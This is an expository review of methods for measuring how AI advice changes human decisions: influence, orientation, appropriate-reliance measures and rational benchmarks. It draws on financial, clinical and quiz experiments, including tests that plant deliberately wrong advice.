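*Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"; Antipov, 2026) describes three experiments in which Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes tested this with more than 1,250 people, using investment tasks in which participants could win or lose real money. Participants first said whether they would rather have financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose a human. They then studied the investment options and made a provisional decision. After receiving a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, they could change the amount they invested.

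In all three experiments, human and AI advice moved decisions by about the same amount. One experiment also found that people who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human adviser, but were no less influenced by the AI's recommendations. Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little effect on how they judge a particular piece of advice. They did not test whether the recommendations were any good, so the experiments measure how far advice moved decisions but not whether it improved them.

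*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), a poster on two investment experiments by the same researchers, reports that the preference for a human adviser was mild. It averaged 56.78 in the first experiment, on a scale where 0 meant a strong preference for an AI, 50 indifference and 100 a strong preference for a human. The average weight of advice was 0.43, with no detectable difference between advisers, which is less surprising given that such a mild preference would predict little. The minority with strong preferences did follow their preferred adviser more. Participants' stated intention to take the advice predicted their behaviour better than their preference between advisers, so an evaluator who can only use a questionnaire should ask about intention.

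*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) compared investment recommendations from ChatGPT with those from a financial professional in three experiments with 1,176 people. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants in one experiment could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. The two advisers wrote their own recommendations, so ChatGPT's advantage may come from the content or wording of its recommendations rather than from people's view of AI.

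People's attitudes to an adviser can also be more favourable than their behaviour suggests. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three conditions. An evaluator relying on the ratings would have concluded that the chatbots were more influential. However, similar overall donations could hide the advisers' influence if they led some people to give more and others to give less.

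Human and AI advice can differ in influence. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive to promote a fund also steered people towards it, but significantly less effectively. By contrast, *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, the American Marketing Association's summary of a meta-analysis, reports a strong "human superiority effect". The meta-analysis distinguishes people who merely evaluate advice from those who must decide whether to follow it, and any questionnaire about advice should do the same.

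Attitudes do help predict whether people respond to advice, especially attitudes about the task at hand. In experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, people were more likely to respond when they believed their adviser's kind, human or AI, was better at that task. For someone who would otherwise respond half the time, holding that belief one standard deviation more strongly raised the chance to about 56%. Being one standard deviation more confident in their own first answer had a much larger effect, lowering the chance to about 36%. When the researchers repeated the art task with the same advice but described it as 65% accurate, the link with belief disappeared, and when they described it as 95% accurate, the estimated link reversed.

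Once a record of people's decisions has shown that advice moved them, an evaluator can use such questions to explain why. Evaluators also need to check experts' accounts of their own choices against a record of their decisions.

| Type of decision | Measure to use | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical estimate | Weight of advice, with the share of people who did not move | Extreme values when the advice is close to the first answer |
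| Choice where the AI contradicts the person | Switch fraction | Ignores how often they disagree |
| Any choice between options | Share of all decisions changed | Includes changes people would have made without advice |
| Series of choices where some agreement is due to chance | Influence Index, with the unadjusted change in agreement | Moves towards and away from the AI cancel out |
| Choice that the person may keep but feel differently about | Change in confidence in the AI's answer | People who are already certain cannot become surer |
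| Question that the person may decline to answer | Change in the share of questions answered | Disappears if the evaluator drops blank responses |

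## Measuring whether the changed decisions are better

The switch fraction and the weight of advice both rise when people move towards the AI, whether its advice is right or wrong. To find out whether the movement helped, an evaluator has to compare people's initial and final decisions with the ground truth.

### Accuracy gain as influence times orientation

Suppose people make N decisions, each once before seeing advice and once after. Before the advice, the correct decisions are the right answers they will keep plus those they will change for the worse. Afterwards, the correct decisions are the same kept answers plus the wrong answers they changed for the better. The kept answers cancel when the evaluator subtracts the first total from the second:

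accuracy gain = (helpful changes − harmful changes) / N

Influence counts every change:

influence = all changes / N

Dividing the first by the second removes N and leaves the *orientation* of the changes:

orientation = (helpful changes − harmful changes) / all changes

Campagner and colleagues use this measure under the name "dominance orientation". It runs from −1, when every change is harmful, to +1, when every change is helpful. Rearranging gives the link between the two main quantities:

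accuracy gain = influence × orientation

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any set of before-and-after decisions. When a question has more than two options, changes from one wrong answer to another increase influence and move orientation towards zero. If nobody changes a decision, orientation is undefined.

Consider two invented assistants, X and Y. With each of them, people make 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, of which they get 700 right alone.

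| | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful changes | 170 | 105 |
| Harmful changes | 30 | 95 |
| Influence | 20% | 20% |
| Orientation | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Final accuracy | 84% | 71% |
| Accuracy gain | 14 points | 1 point |

X and Y have the same influence, but their orientations show that most of X's changes help, while Y's nearly cancel out.

The accuracy gain counts helpful and harmful changes equally, though their consequences often differ. Talking a doctor out of a correct cancer diagnosis may do far more harm than correcting a false alarm does good. X makes 5.7 helpful changes for each harmful one, so it does good overall unless a harmful change does more than 5.7 times as much harm as a helpful one does good. For Y, the limit is only 1.1 times.

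Orientation also depends on who is using the AI. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, its mistakes are unrelated to its users' mistakes, and they always adopt its answer. Novices who are right 70% of the time on their own will make 27 helpful and 7 harmful changes per 100 decisions, which is an orientation of 0.59. Experts who are right 95% of the time on their own will make 4.5 helpful and 9.5 harmful changes, which is an orientation of −0.36. To compare two AIs on orientation, an evaluator should therefore test them with similar people and cases.

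Changes that people would have made anyway also distort orientation. In the earlier example, 6% of answers changed when people answered twice without seeing advice. If half of those changes were helpful and half harmful, subtracting them from X's results would lower its influence from 20% to 14% and raise its orientation from 0.70 to 1, while the gain would stay at 14 points. The subtraction assumes that people who see advice still make those changes.

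### Right advice adopted and wrong advice resisted

A low orientation can mean that the AI gave poor advice or that people followed the wrong parts of it. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator needs to know how often the AI was right when it contradicted the person. X was right in 240 of the 300 cases where it contradicted people, and Y was right in 150 of 290.

If every change was a switch to the AI's answer, the switch fraction is 200/300 = 0.67 for X and 200/290 = 0.69 for Y. The two are nearly equal because the switch fraction counts switches to right and wrong answers alike.

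Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) use two separate measures in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. "Relative AI reliance" is the share of correct advice that people adopt when their first answer was wrong, and "relative self-reliance" is the share of wrong advice that they resist when their first answer was right.

| | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice adopted | 170/240 = 0.71 | 105/150 = 0.70 |
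| Wrong advice resisted | 30/60 = 0.50 | 45/140 = 0.32 |

Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, which many earlier studies had counted. Counting them hides a difference that Schemmer and colleagues consider ethically important, between people who gave up a right answer because of the AI and people who were already wrong before the AI confirmed their answer.

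An evaluator needs both shares. Someone who never changes an answer resists all wrong advice but adopts no correct advice, and someone who always follows the AI adopts all of both. Neither shows any *discrimination*, the ability to follow the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. A simple measure of discrimination is the share of correct advice that people adopt minus the share of wrong advice that they follow. This is 0.71 − 0.50 = 0.21 for X and 0.70 − 0.68 = 0.02 for Y, so Y's users can barely tell its correct advice from its wrong advice.

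The shares also explain part of X's larger gain. If Y's users had followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as X's users, they would have made about 106 helpful changes and 70 harmful ones, for a gain of 3.6 points instead of 1. The other ten or so points of X's advantage come from its advice, which was right far more often than Y's when it contradicted people. Someone trying to improve Y should start with its advice.

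Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people and later excluded one. Each participant judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict on each and could then revise their answer. Half of the participants also saw an explanation that highlighted the words behind the AI's verdict.

| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice adopted | 29.6% | 38.9% |
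| Wrong advice resisted | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People without explanations followed 28.1% of the wrong advice and adopted 29.6% of the correct advice, so they hardly distinguished between the two. The researchers take the 71.9% of wrong advice resisted as a sign that these people could recognise it, but they resisted it mainly because they rarely changed their answers. With explanations, the gap between the rates for correct and wrong advice grew to about eight percentage points. The rise in correct advice adopted was barely statistically significant, and the small fall in wrong advice resisted could easily be due to chance.

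The accuracy figures from this experiment would not carry over to ordinary use. The AI was usually right on 86% of reviews, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was right on only half. If the AI's mistakes were unrelated to people's own, and people responded to its advice at the same rates, the group without explanations would have gained about nine points at the AI's usual accuracy instead of losing 1.6. People might also follow a more accurate AI more often. The shares of advice adopted and resisted depend less directly on how often the AI errs, so they are more useful for comparing experiments.

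*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) used the same measures in a study where 46 people decided whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version of the AI had learned from balanced data and the other from data with too many dengue cases. The study found that the skewed version made it harder for people to follow the AI when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong, while people using the balanced version improved at this over time. With three possible diagnoses, a person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. Neither of Schemmer's measures covers a switch between two wrong diagnoses, so an evaluator should count these switches separately.

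### When accuracy rises because people follow more

Accuracy can improve even if people have no idea which advice is right. Schoeffer and colleagues show this for yes-or-no decisions in which people see the advice from the start. Suppose a person follows a share A of all recommendations, regardless of whether they are right. The person's final answer is correct after following right advice or rejecting wrong advice, so the expected accuracy is:

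accuracy = A × AI's accuracy + (1 − A) × (1 − AI's accuracy)

If the AI is right 70% of the time and the person follows 70% of its advice, accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. If the person follows 90%, accuracy rises to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. A more assertive tone could therefore add eight percentage points by making people follow the AI more often, without helping them spot its mistakes.

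Those eight points are a real improvement, but they depend on the AI being right more than half the time. If it were right only 40% of the time on a new type of question, the same increase in how often people follow it would lower their accuracy from 46% to 42%.

Schoeffer and colleagues also calculate the highest and lowest accuracy possible when people follow a given share of an AI's advice. Someone who follows 70% of the advice of an AI that is 70% accurate could score anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which advice they follow. In one hypothetical example, people start out following half of this AI's advice and scoring 50%. Two kinds of explanation each raise their score to 60%. With the first, people follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. With the second, they follow 90%, and the 10% they reject is all correct. The accuracy gain is the same, but people learned when to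 follow the AI only from the first explanation.

The researchers suggest scoring the quality of people's reliance from 0 to 1, where 0 is the lowest accuracy possible for the share of advice they follow and 1 is the highest. This score is easy to misread because people who can't tell good advice from bad don't always get the same value. With an AI that is 70% accurate, they score 0.5 if they follow half of its advice and 0.3 if they follow 70% or more. A simpler test is to compare people's actual accuracy with the result of the formula above.

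Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed data from an experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan in which the AI was right about 67% of the time. People who saw fixed explanations followed 85.9% of its advice and made the right decision 61.5% of the time. Those who saw interactive explanations followed 87.9% and were right 60.7% of the time. According to the formula, people who followed the same shares of advice but chose at random which advice to follow would be right 62.5% and 63.2% of the time, so neither group did better than chance at choosing which advice to follow.

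The method needs no initial decision, so it suits tools that show their advice immediately. But without an initial decision, it cannot measure influence. Suppose someone who is right 80% of the time ignores an AI whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Their answers will match the AI's in 80% of the cases where it is right and 20% of the cases where it is wrong. They will appear excellent at choosing which advice to follow, although the AI has not affected any of their decisions.

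When initial decisions are available, an evaluator can apply the same reasoning only to the cases where the person and the AI disagreed. If X's users had chosen at random which 200 of its 300 contradictions to accept, they would have made 160 helpful changes and 40 harmful ones, for a gain of 12 points. Their ability to tell good advice from bad therefore accounts for only two of the 14 points they actually gained. They would have gained 18 points by accepting every contradiction, because X alone is right 88% of the time.

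Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if people with the AI outperform both people alone and the AI alone. An AI can greatly improve its users' decisions and still fail this test, if those users do no better than the AI alone. The test is useful for deciding whether to keep a person in the process, but it is too strict for deciding whether the AI helps that person.

### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

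If people make poor use of advice, they may be following it too often, too rarely or in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate these problems by comparing people's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who must choose between the person's first answer and the AI's. The method has four steps:

1. Calculate the *rational baseline*, the better of two simple policies: always keeping the person's answer or always taking the AI's.
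2. Calculate the *rational benchmark*, the best average score possible for someone who sees each case and both answers, and knows how likely each answer is to be right.
3. Calculate the benchmark at the observed reliance level. Here the ideal decision-maker must follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as people did, but can choose the disagreements where this is most likely to pay off.
4. Measure the score that people actually achieved.

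The difference between the rational benchmark and the rational baseline is the most that combining the two sources of advice can add. Guo and colleagues express both kinds of loss as fractions of it:

reliance loss = (rational benchmark − benchmark at observed reliance) / (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

discrimination loss = (benchmark at observed reliance − actual score) / (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

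Reliance loss is the drop in decision quality from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the drop from following it in the wrong cases.

To illustrate the calculation with Assistant Y, suppose also that 190 of its 290 disagreements with people concern routine cases, where Y is right 130 times, and the other 100 concern unusual cases, where it is right only 20 times. An ideal decision-maker who can tell the two types apart, but knows nothing else about the cases, will follow Y on routine cases and keep the person's answer on unusual ones.

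| Quantity | How the decisions are made | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Always follow Y | 71.0% |
| Rational benchmark | Follow Y in the 190 routine disagreements only | 77.0% |
| Benchmark at observed reliance | Follow Y in those 190 and in 10 unusual ones | 76.4% |
| Actual score | People follow Y in 200 disagreements of their own choosing | 71.0% |

People could gain at most six points over the baseline. The reliance loss is 0.6/6 = 0.1 and the discrimination loss is 5.4/6 = 0.9. Y's users follow it in 200 disagreements when the ideal is 190, so a general warning to trust it less would achieve very little. They need to know that Y is unreliable on unusual cases.

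Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered LSAT questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants saw the AI's answer either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. In every condition, people with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone, but adding explanations brought no detectable further improvement. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much, since with explanations accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong.

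The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would. But the benchmark at the observed reliance level was very close to the rational benchmark, so following the AI too often had only slightly lowered their performance. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations should help people recognise when the AI is likely to fail, rather than change their overall trust in it.

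They also reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who answered before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Schoeffer and colleagues found something similar in an image-classification task, where answering first brought how often people followed the AI closer to the ideal but lowered accuracy. Asking for a first answer may therefore stop people from following an AI too often without helping them see when it is wrong.

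The method can also show that an experiment had little chance of finding a benefit. In data from another hotel-review study, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by considering people's answers as well. The rational benchmark was therefore barely above the rational baseline.

The results depend on what the ideal decision-maker is assumed to know. If it knew the correct answer in every case, the rational benchmark for Y would be 85% instead of 77%, the reliance loss would rise from 0.1 to 0.36, and the discrimination loss would fall from 0.9 to 0.64. This matters in practice because many experiments contain few cases that are alike. Treating each case as unique lets the ideal decision-maker learn the answers from the data, which makes the benchmark too high. Guo and colleagues used this benchmark as an upper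 limit for their main results, then grouped similar cases to obtain a lower limit and reached the same conclusions.

### Whether it is fair to judge by hindsight

Guo and colleagues object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People cannot know in advance which advice is right, so the definition can count a sensible decision as a mistake. For example, a doctor might know that an AI is right in 90% of her disagreements with it but have no way to recognise the other 10%. Her best policy is to follow it every time, but she would then reject none of its wrong advice, which looks like extreme overreliance.

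Guo and colleagues add that the usual definition can lead researchers to the wrong remedy. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they would have scored higher by always following it. Yet several studies with this result attributed most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice. The definition also treats all mistakes alike. Following an AI that was slightly less likely to be right than the person counts the same as following one that was almost certainly wrong.

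X shows how this could mislead a designer. Its users missed 70 helpful changes by rejecting correct advice and made 30 harmful ones by accepting wrong advice. Making them more sceptical would therefore make their decisions worse, unless the designer could also help them tell correct advice from wrong advice. But a designer who saw only that they adopted 71% of correct advice and resisted 50% of wrong advice might decide to make them more sceptical.

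Fok and Weld call the two approaches "outcome-graded" and "strategy-graded" reliance. Grading by strategy is fairer to the person, because the grade depends on whether following the AI was a reasonable choice given what they could have known. But the outcome matters more for judging the AI, because a patient whose doctor abandons a correct diagnosis is worse off even if the doctor had good reason to trust the advice.

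Luck also affects some simple measures less than others. Across many cases, the doctor's good policy would produce far more helpful changes than harmful ones, so her accuracy gain and orientation would both be high. But the share of wrong advice she resisted would stay at zero, however many cases the evaluator added. That share is safest as one half of a measure of discrimination, where her score of zero would correctly show that she cannot tell right advice from wrong.

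The simpler measures also have practical advantages. They require only the four pieces of data listed earlier for each case, so two evaluators with the same data will get the same result. Guo and colleagues' method also requires a judgement about what an ideal decision-maker could have known, and it does not yet apply to numerical estimates, where people often choose a figure between their own and the AI's.

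Campagner and colleagues say that Guo's definition of reliance ignores whether people reject wrong advice. This is true of the reliance level by itself, but discrimination loss includes the loss from accepting wrong advice. They also object that Schemmer's measures, like the switch fraction, use only part of the data, and they prefer odds ratios that use all the cases. But we can't learn how people respond to wrong advice from cases where the AI was right, so including those cases cannot make that estimate much more certain.

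It makes sense to report the counts of helpful and harmful changes first, then the shares of correct advice that people adopted and wrong advice that they resisted. The comparison with an ideal decision-maker is most useful after that, when someone has to choose between changing how much people trust the AI and helping them recognise its mistakes.

### Influence and accuracy in four clinical studies

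Campagner and colleagues calculated influence and orientation for four studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and decided again. Two are the MRI and X-ray studies described earlier. In the third, 21 medical professionals classified 20 recordings of the heart's electrical activity (ECGs) with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. In the fourth, 274 specialists and trainees assessed short endoscopy videos for bleeding and inflammation in the gut, with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time.

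The paper reports a total of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the four groups it describes add up to 314 people. About 12,000 of the decisions came from the endoscopy study, so any combined figure mostly reflects that study.

Multiplying influence by orientation gives the fall in the error rate, which is the same as the accuracy gain.

| Study | Final agreement with the AI | Influence | Orientation | Fall in error rate |
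|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 81% | 8% | 0.38 | about 3 points |
| ECG | 79% | 10% | 0.71 | about 7 points |
| X-ray | 72% | 24% | 0.39 | about 9 points |
| MRI | 71% | 6% | 0.18 | about 1 point |

Agreement with the AI was again a poor guide to improvement. It was highest in the endoscopy study, where errors fell by only three points. In the ECG study, 27% of the final diagnoses that matched the AI's were wrong.

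The table also shows that the X-ray and ECG studies reached similar gains in different ways. Orthopaedists in the X-ray study changed many decisions with moderate success, while ECG participants changed fewer than half as many but were usually right to do so. Changes in the endoscopy and X-ray studies had almost the same orientation, so the X-ray study's larger gain came from greater influence.

The ECG figure is probably too low. Participants could revise their diagnosis after seeing the AI's verdict and again after reading a written explanation, and the published influence figure appears to average the two rounds. Participants were right 56% of the time before any advice. Combined with the reported change in the odds of an error, this implies a total improvement of about 11 percentage points.

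Clinicians in the MRI and endoscopy studies often ignored advice that would have helped them. When radiologists were wrong about an MRI scan and the AI was right, they usually kept their own answer. By the researchers' measure, the odds of rejecting correct advice were about seven times the odds of adopting it in the MRI study, and about twice in the endoscopy study. The simulated AIs were right 80% of the time, so clinicians might have gained more if they had been a little more willing to follow them.

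Less experienced people gained more in two of the studies. Novices changed 25% of their ECG diagnoses after seeing the AI's verdict, with an orientation of 0.73, which implies a gain of about 18 points. Experts changed 6% with an orientation of 0.45, a gain of about three points. In the X-ray study, trainee doctors gained about 18 points and sub-specialists about three. This would fit with experts having fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to lose. In the endoscopy study, by far the largest, specialists and trainees both gained about three points.

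Orthopaedists with low confidence had the highest Influence Index of any group in the X-ray study, but their orientation was −0.06, so the advice made their decisions slightly worse on average. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.11 to −0.01 for this orientation, which is too narrow to be right. With seven orthopaedists and 12 images, the low-confidence group could have changed only about ten decisions. If one helpful change had been harmful instead, the orientation would have shifted by about 0.2, twice the width of the interval.

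The endoscopy results are more precise, but participants watched each video first without the AI and then again with its markings on the screen. No comparison group watched twice unaided, so part of the three-point gain could come from the second viewing.

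## Testing people with advice that is wrong on purpose

People who use an accurate AI rarely receive bad advice, so an ordinary evaluation provides little evidence of how they respond to bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, saw a language model's answer and its sources, and answered again. The physician was initially right and the model wrong in only 48 of the 736 decisions. Researchers can collect more of these cases by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it.

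### Setting up the test

The researcher starts with cases that have an established correct answer and prepares both right and wrong advice for each. Every participant sees some cases with right advice, some with wrong advice and some with none. The researcher rotates the cases between these conditions, as in a crossover design, because otherwise the wrong advice might fall mostly on the hardest cases. Participants should know that the AI can make mistakes, but not which advice is wrong.

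The cases without advice show how many people would have made the same mistake anyway. Suppose 15% of people choose a particular wrong answer on their own and 40% choose it when the AI recommends it. The advice then accounts for 25 percentage points. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of radiology residents, uses a simpler rule that counts any response matching the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, which would give 40% in this example. The difference between the two measures was large in simulated consultations by Cusacovich and colleagues, because doctors often matched the AI's wrong diagnoses without seeing them.

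Rejecting the advice should take as much effort in the test as it does in the real tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct its errors when a correction took extra work. If a hospital's software makes doctors write a justification for overriding the AI, a test that lets them override it with one click will underestimate how often they follow bad advice.

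Afterwards, the researcher tells participants which advice was wrong and gives them the correct answers, since a doctor might otherwise leave with a false belief about a disease. This debriefing may not fully undo the effect of the advice. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, reports an experiment in which people wrote essays on contested issues while a program suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the suggestions. Warning them beforehand did not prevent the shift, and debriefing them afterwards did not reverse it. False beliefs about facts may be easier to correct, and the researcher can check whether they have been corrected by asking some of the questions again. Planting cases in a live system needs further safeguards, because someone could act on the advice before the debriefing.

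### How often the advice should be wrong

Suppose each participant sees 20 cases and the evaluator wants to observe 200 responses to wrong advice. The evaluator needs 200 participants if 5% of the advice is wrong, but only 20 if 50% is wrong.

But people learn from the errors they notice. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had language models argue for the wrong answer on about half of the questions in a ten-question quiz (*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*). With each question, people became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while their acceptance of its right answers barely changed.

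Frequent errors can make people suspicious of the advice, so a test with many errors can underestimate how often they would follow a mistake by an AI that is usually right. One remedy is to begin with several pieces of correct advice and analyse responses to the first planted error separately. If the budget allows, the evaluator can also run the test at two error rates and compare the responses.

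### How plausible the errors should be

Useful errors are plausible but possible to detect. Almost nobody will follow an absurd suggestion, and if participants have no way to detect an error, the test measures only their general trust in the AI. Researchers can write the errors themselves or use the AI's own mistakes. Writing them makes it possible to test right and wrong advice on the same case, but invented errors may be more or less tempting than real ones. The AI's own mistakes are realistic, but they may occur in cases that people also find difficult.

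Chanda and colleagues used the model's own mistakes and found that physicians gave up right answers more often when those mistakes seemed plausible. Physicians judged whether each source the model cited supported its answer. When the model was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one source seemed to support the wrong answer.

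Researchers who planted only errors that lacked convincing sources would have concluded that these physicians were nearly immune to bad advice. But the sources may not have caused the whole difference, because a physician who already found the model's answer persuasive may have read its sources more generously. Researchers could test this by randomly attaching either convincing or irrelevant sources to the same wrong answer.

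### Susceptibility and net benefit

A test that contains only wrong advice measures *susceptibility*, which is how far bad advice lowers people's accuracy. It cannot show whether the AI helps them overall, because they never have the chance to benefit from good advice. If the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, the two effects combine as follows:

accuracy gain = (1 − e) × gain when the AI is right − e × loss when the AI is wrong

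Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured both effects. They asked 623 members of the public to judge whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, chosen so that the AI's unaltered predictions were right for ten and wrong for two, close to its usual accuracy. Some participants saw only the prediction and the AI's confidence, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation.

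| What people saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Prediction with a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction with similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction with text by GPT-4V | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

For the version with text, the formula gives 5/6 × 13.4 − 1/6 × 21.1 = 7.7 points, which matches the measured change. If the AI had been wrong half the time and people had responded in the same way, the result would have been a loss of 3.9 points.

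A test with only wrong advice would also have favoured the wrong design, the prediction without an explanation, because it did the least damage when the AI was wrong. On these figures, the version with a text explanation produces the larger gain at any error rate low enough for the AI to help at all. A developer might still prefer the prediction alone if a missed melanoma is much worse than a false alarm, but that choice requires results for both correct and wrong advice.

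### An AI that is almost always wrong

Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately studied only wrong advice, in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always say "I don't know". The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions because language models tend to invent answers to such questions. Some participants could use a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which was almost always wrong, and the others had no AI.

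In the first experiment, participants could ask the model each question live. It failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the later experiments used answers the researchers recorded from it beforehand. Participants chose whether to see these answers in all but the fifth experiment, where they appeared automatically. In the last three experiments, half of the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for "I don't know".

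| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, unpaid | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 2, unpaid | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 3, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3, paid for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 4, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4, paid for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 5, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
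| 5, paid for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the AI attempted nearly every question but got far fewer right than people without it. Across the unpaid groups in the last three experiments, accuracy was 27.5% without the AI and 9.2% with it. The AI therefore replaced answers that people would have got right, as well as leading them to guess where they would otherwise have left a blank.

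Their confidence moved in the opposite direction, though only the third experiment measured it. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it when people were not paid for accuracy. When they were paid for accuracy, it was 37.7 without the AI and 73.5 with it.

Payment made people more careful with the AI but did not remove its effect. In the third experiment, they asked for its answer on 4.9 of the six questions when paid for accuracy, compared with 5.4 when unpaid. In the fourth, where every question came with a reminder of the payment, the figures were 4.5 and 5.3. With the AI present, payment raised accuracy by five to seven percentage points in each experiment. Without the AI, payment raised accuracy only in the third.

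Payment raised the rate of "I don't know" by at most six percentage points among people with the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payment on this rate, but they found no clear sign of that in any of the three experiments. At the rates in the fourth experiment, a paid participant would lose about 36 cents over six questions with the AI and 3 cents without it, but would lose nothing by answering "I don't know" every time.

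The researchers argue that because the advice was usually wrong, following it cannot count as sensible delegation. But the participants did not know it was wrong. The payment rule made answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeded 50%, so a person who believed the AI was usually reliable had good reason to answer. In the experiments, people badly misjudged the AI's reliability on these questions, but it is less clear that they would be wrong to treat a better AI the same way.

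When the researchers put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others, so access to one of these models might have raised accuracy. Nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers become as rare when the AI is usually right. If they do, losing them might do little harm.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

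In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* addresses a similar question using brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without help from an AI that sometimes raised a false alarm. The table compares the two studies by the readers' experience.

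| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated normal, no AI | Brain scans rated normal, AI false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience reduced the effect in both studies. The mammography figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they combine the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the radiologists never used a real AI tool. The aneurysm study includes an unaided reading of the same scans, which makes the harm easier to isolate, but each of its percentages is based on only 30 ratings.

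*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and were free to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), specifies that the cases appear in random order and that the assessors do not know which group each physician is in.

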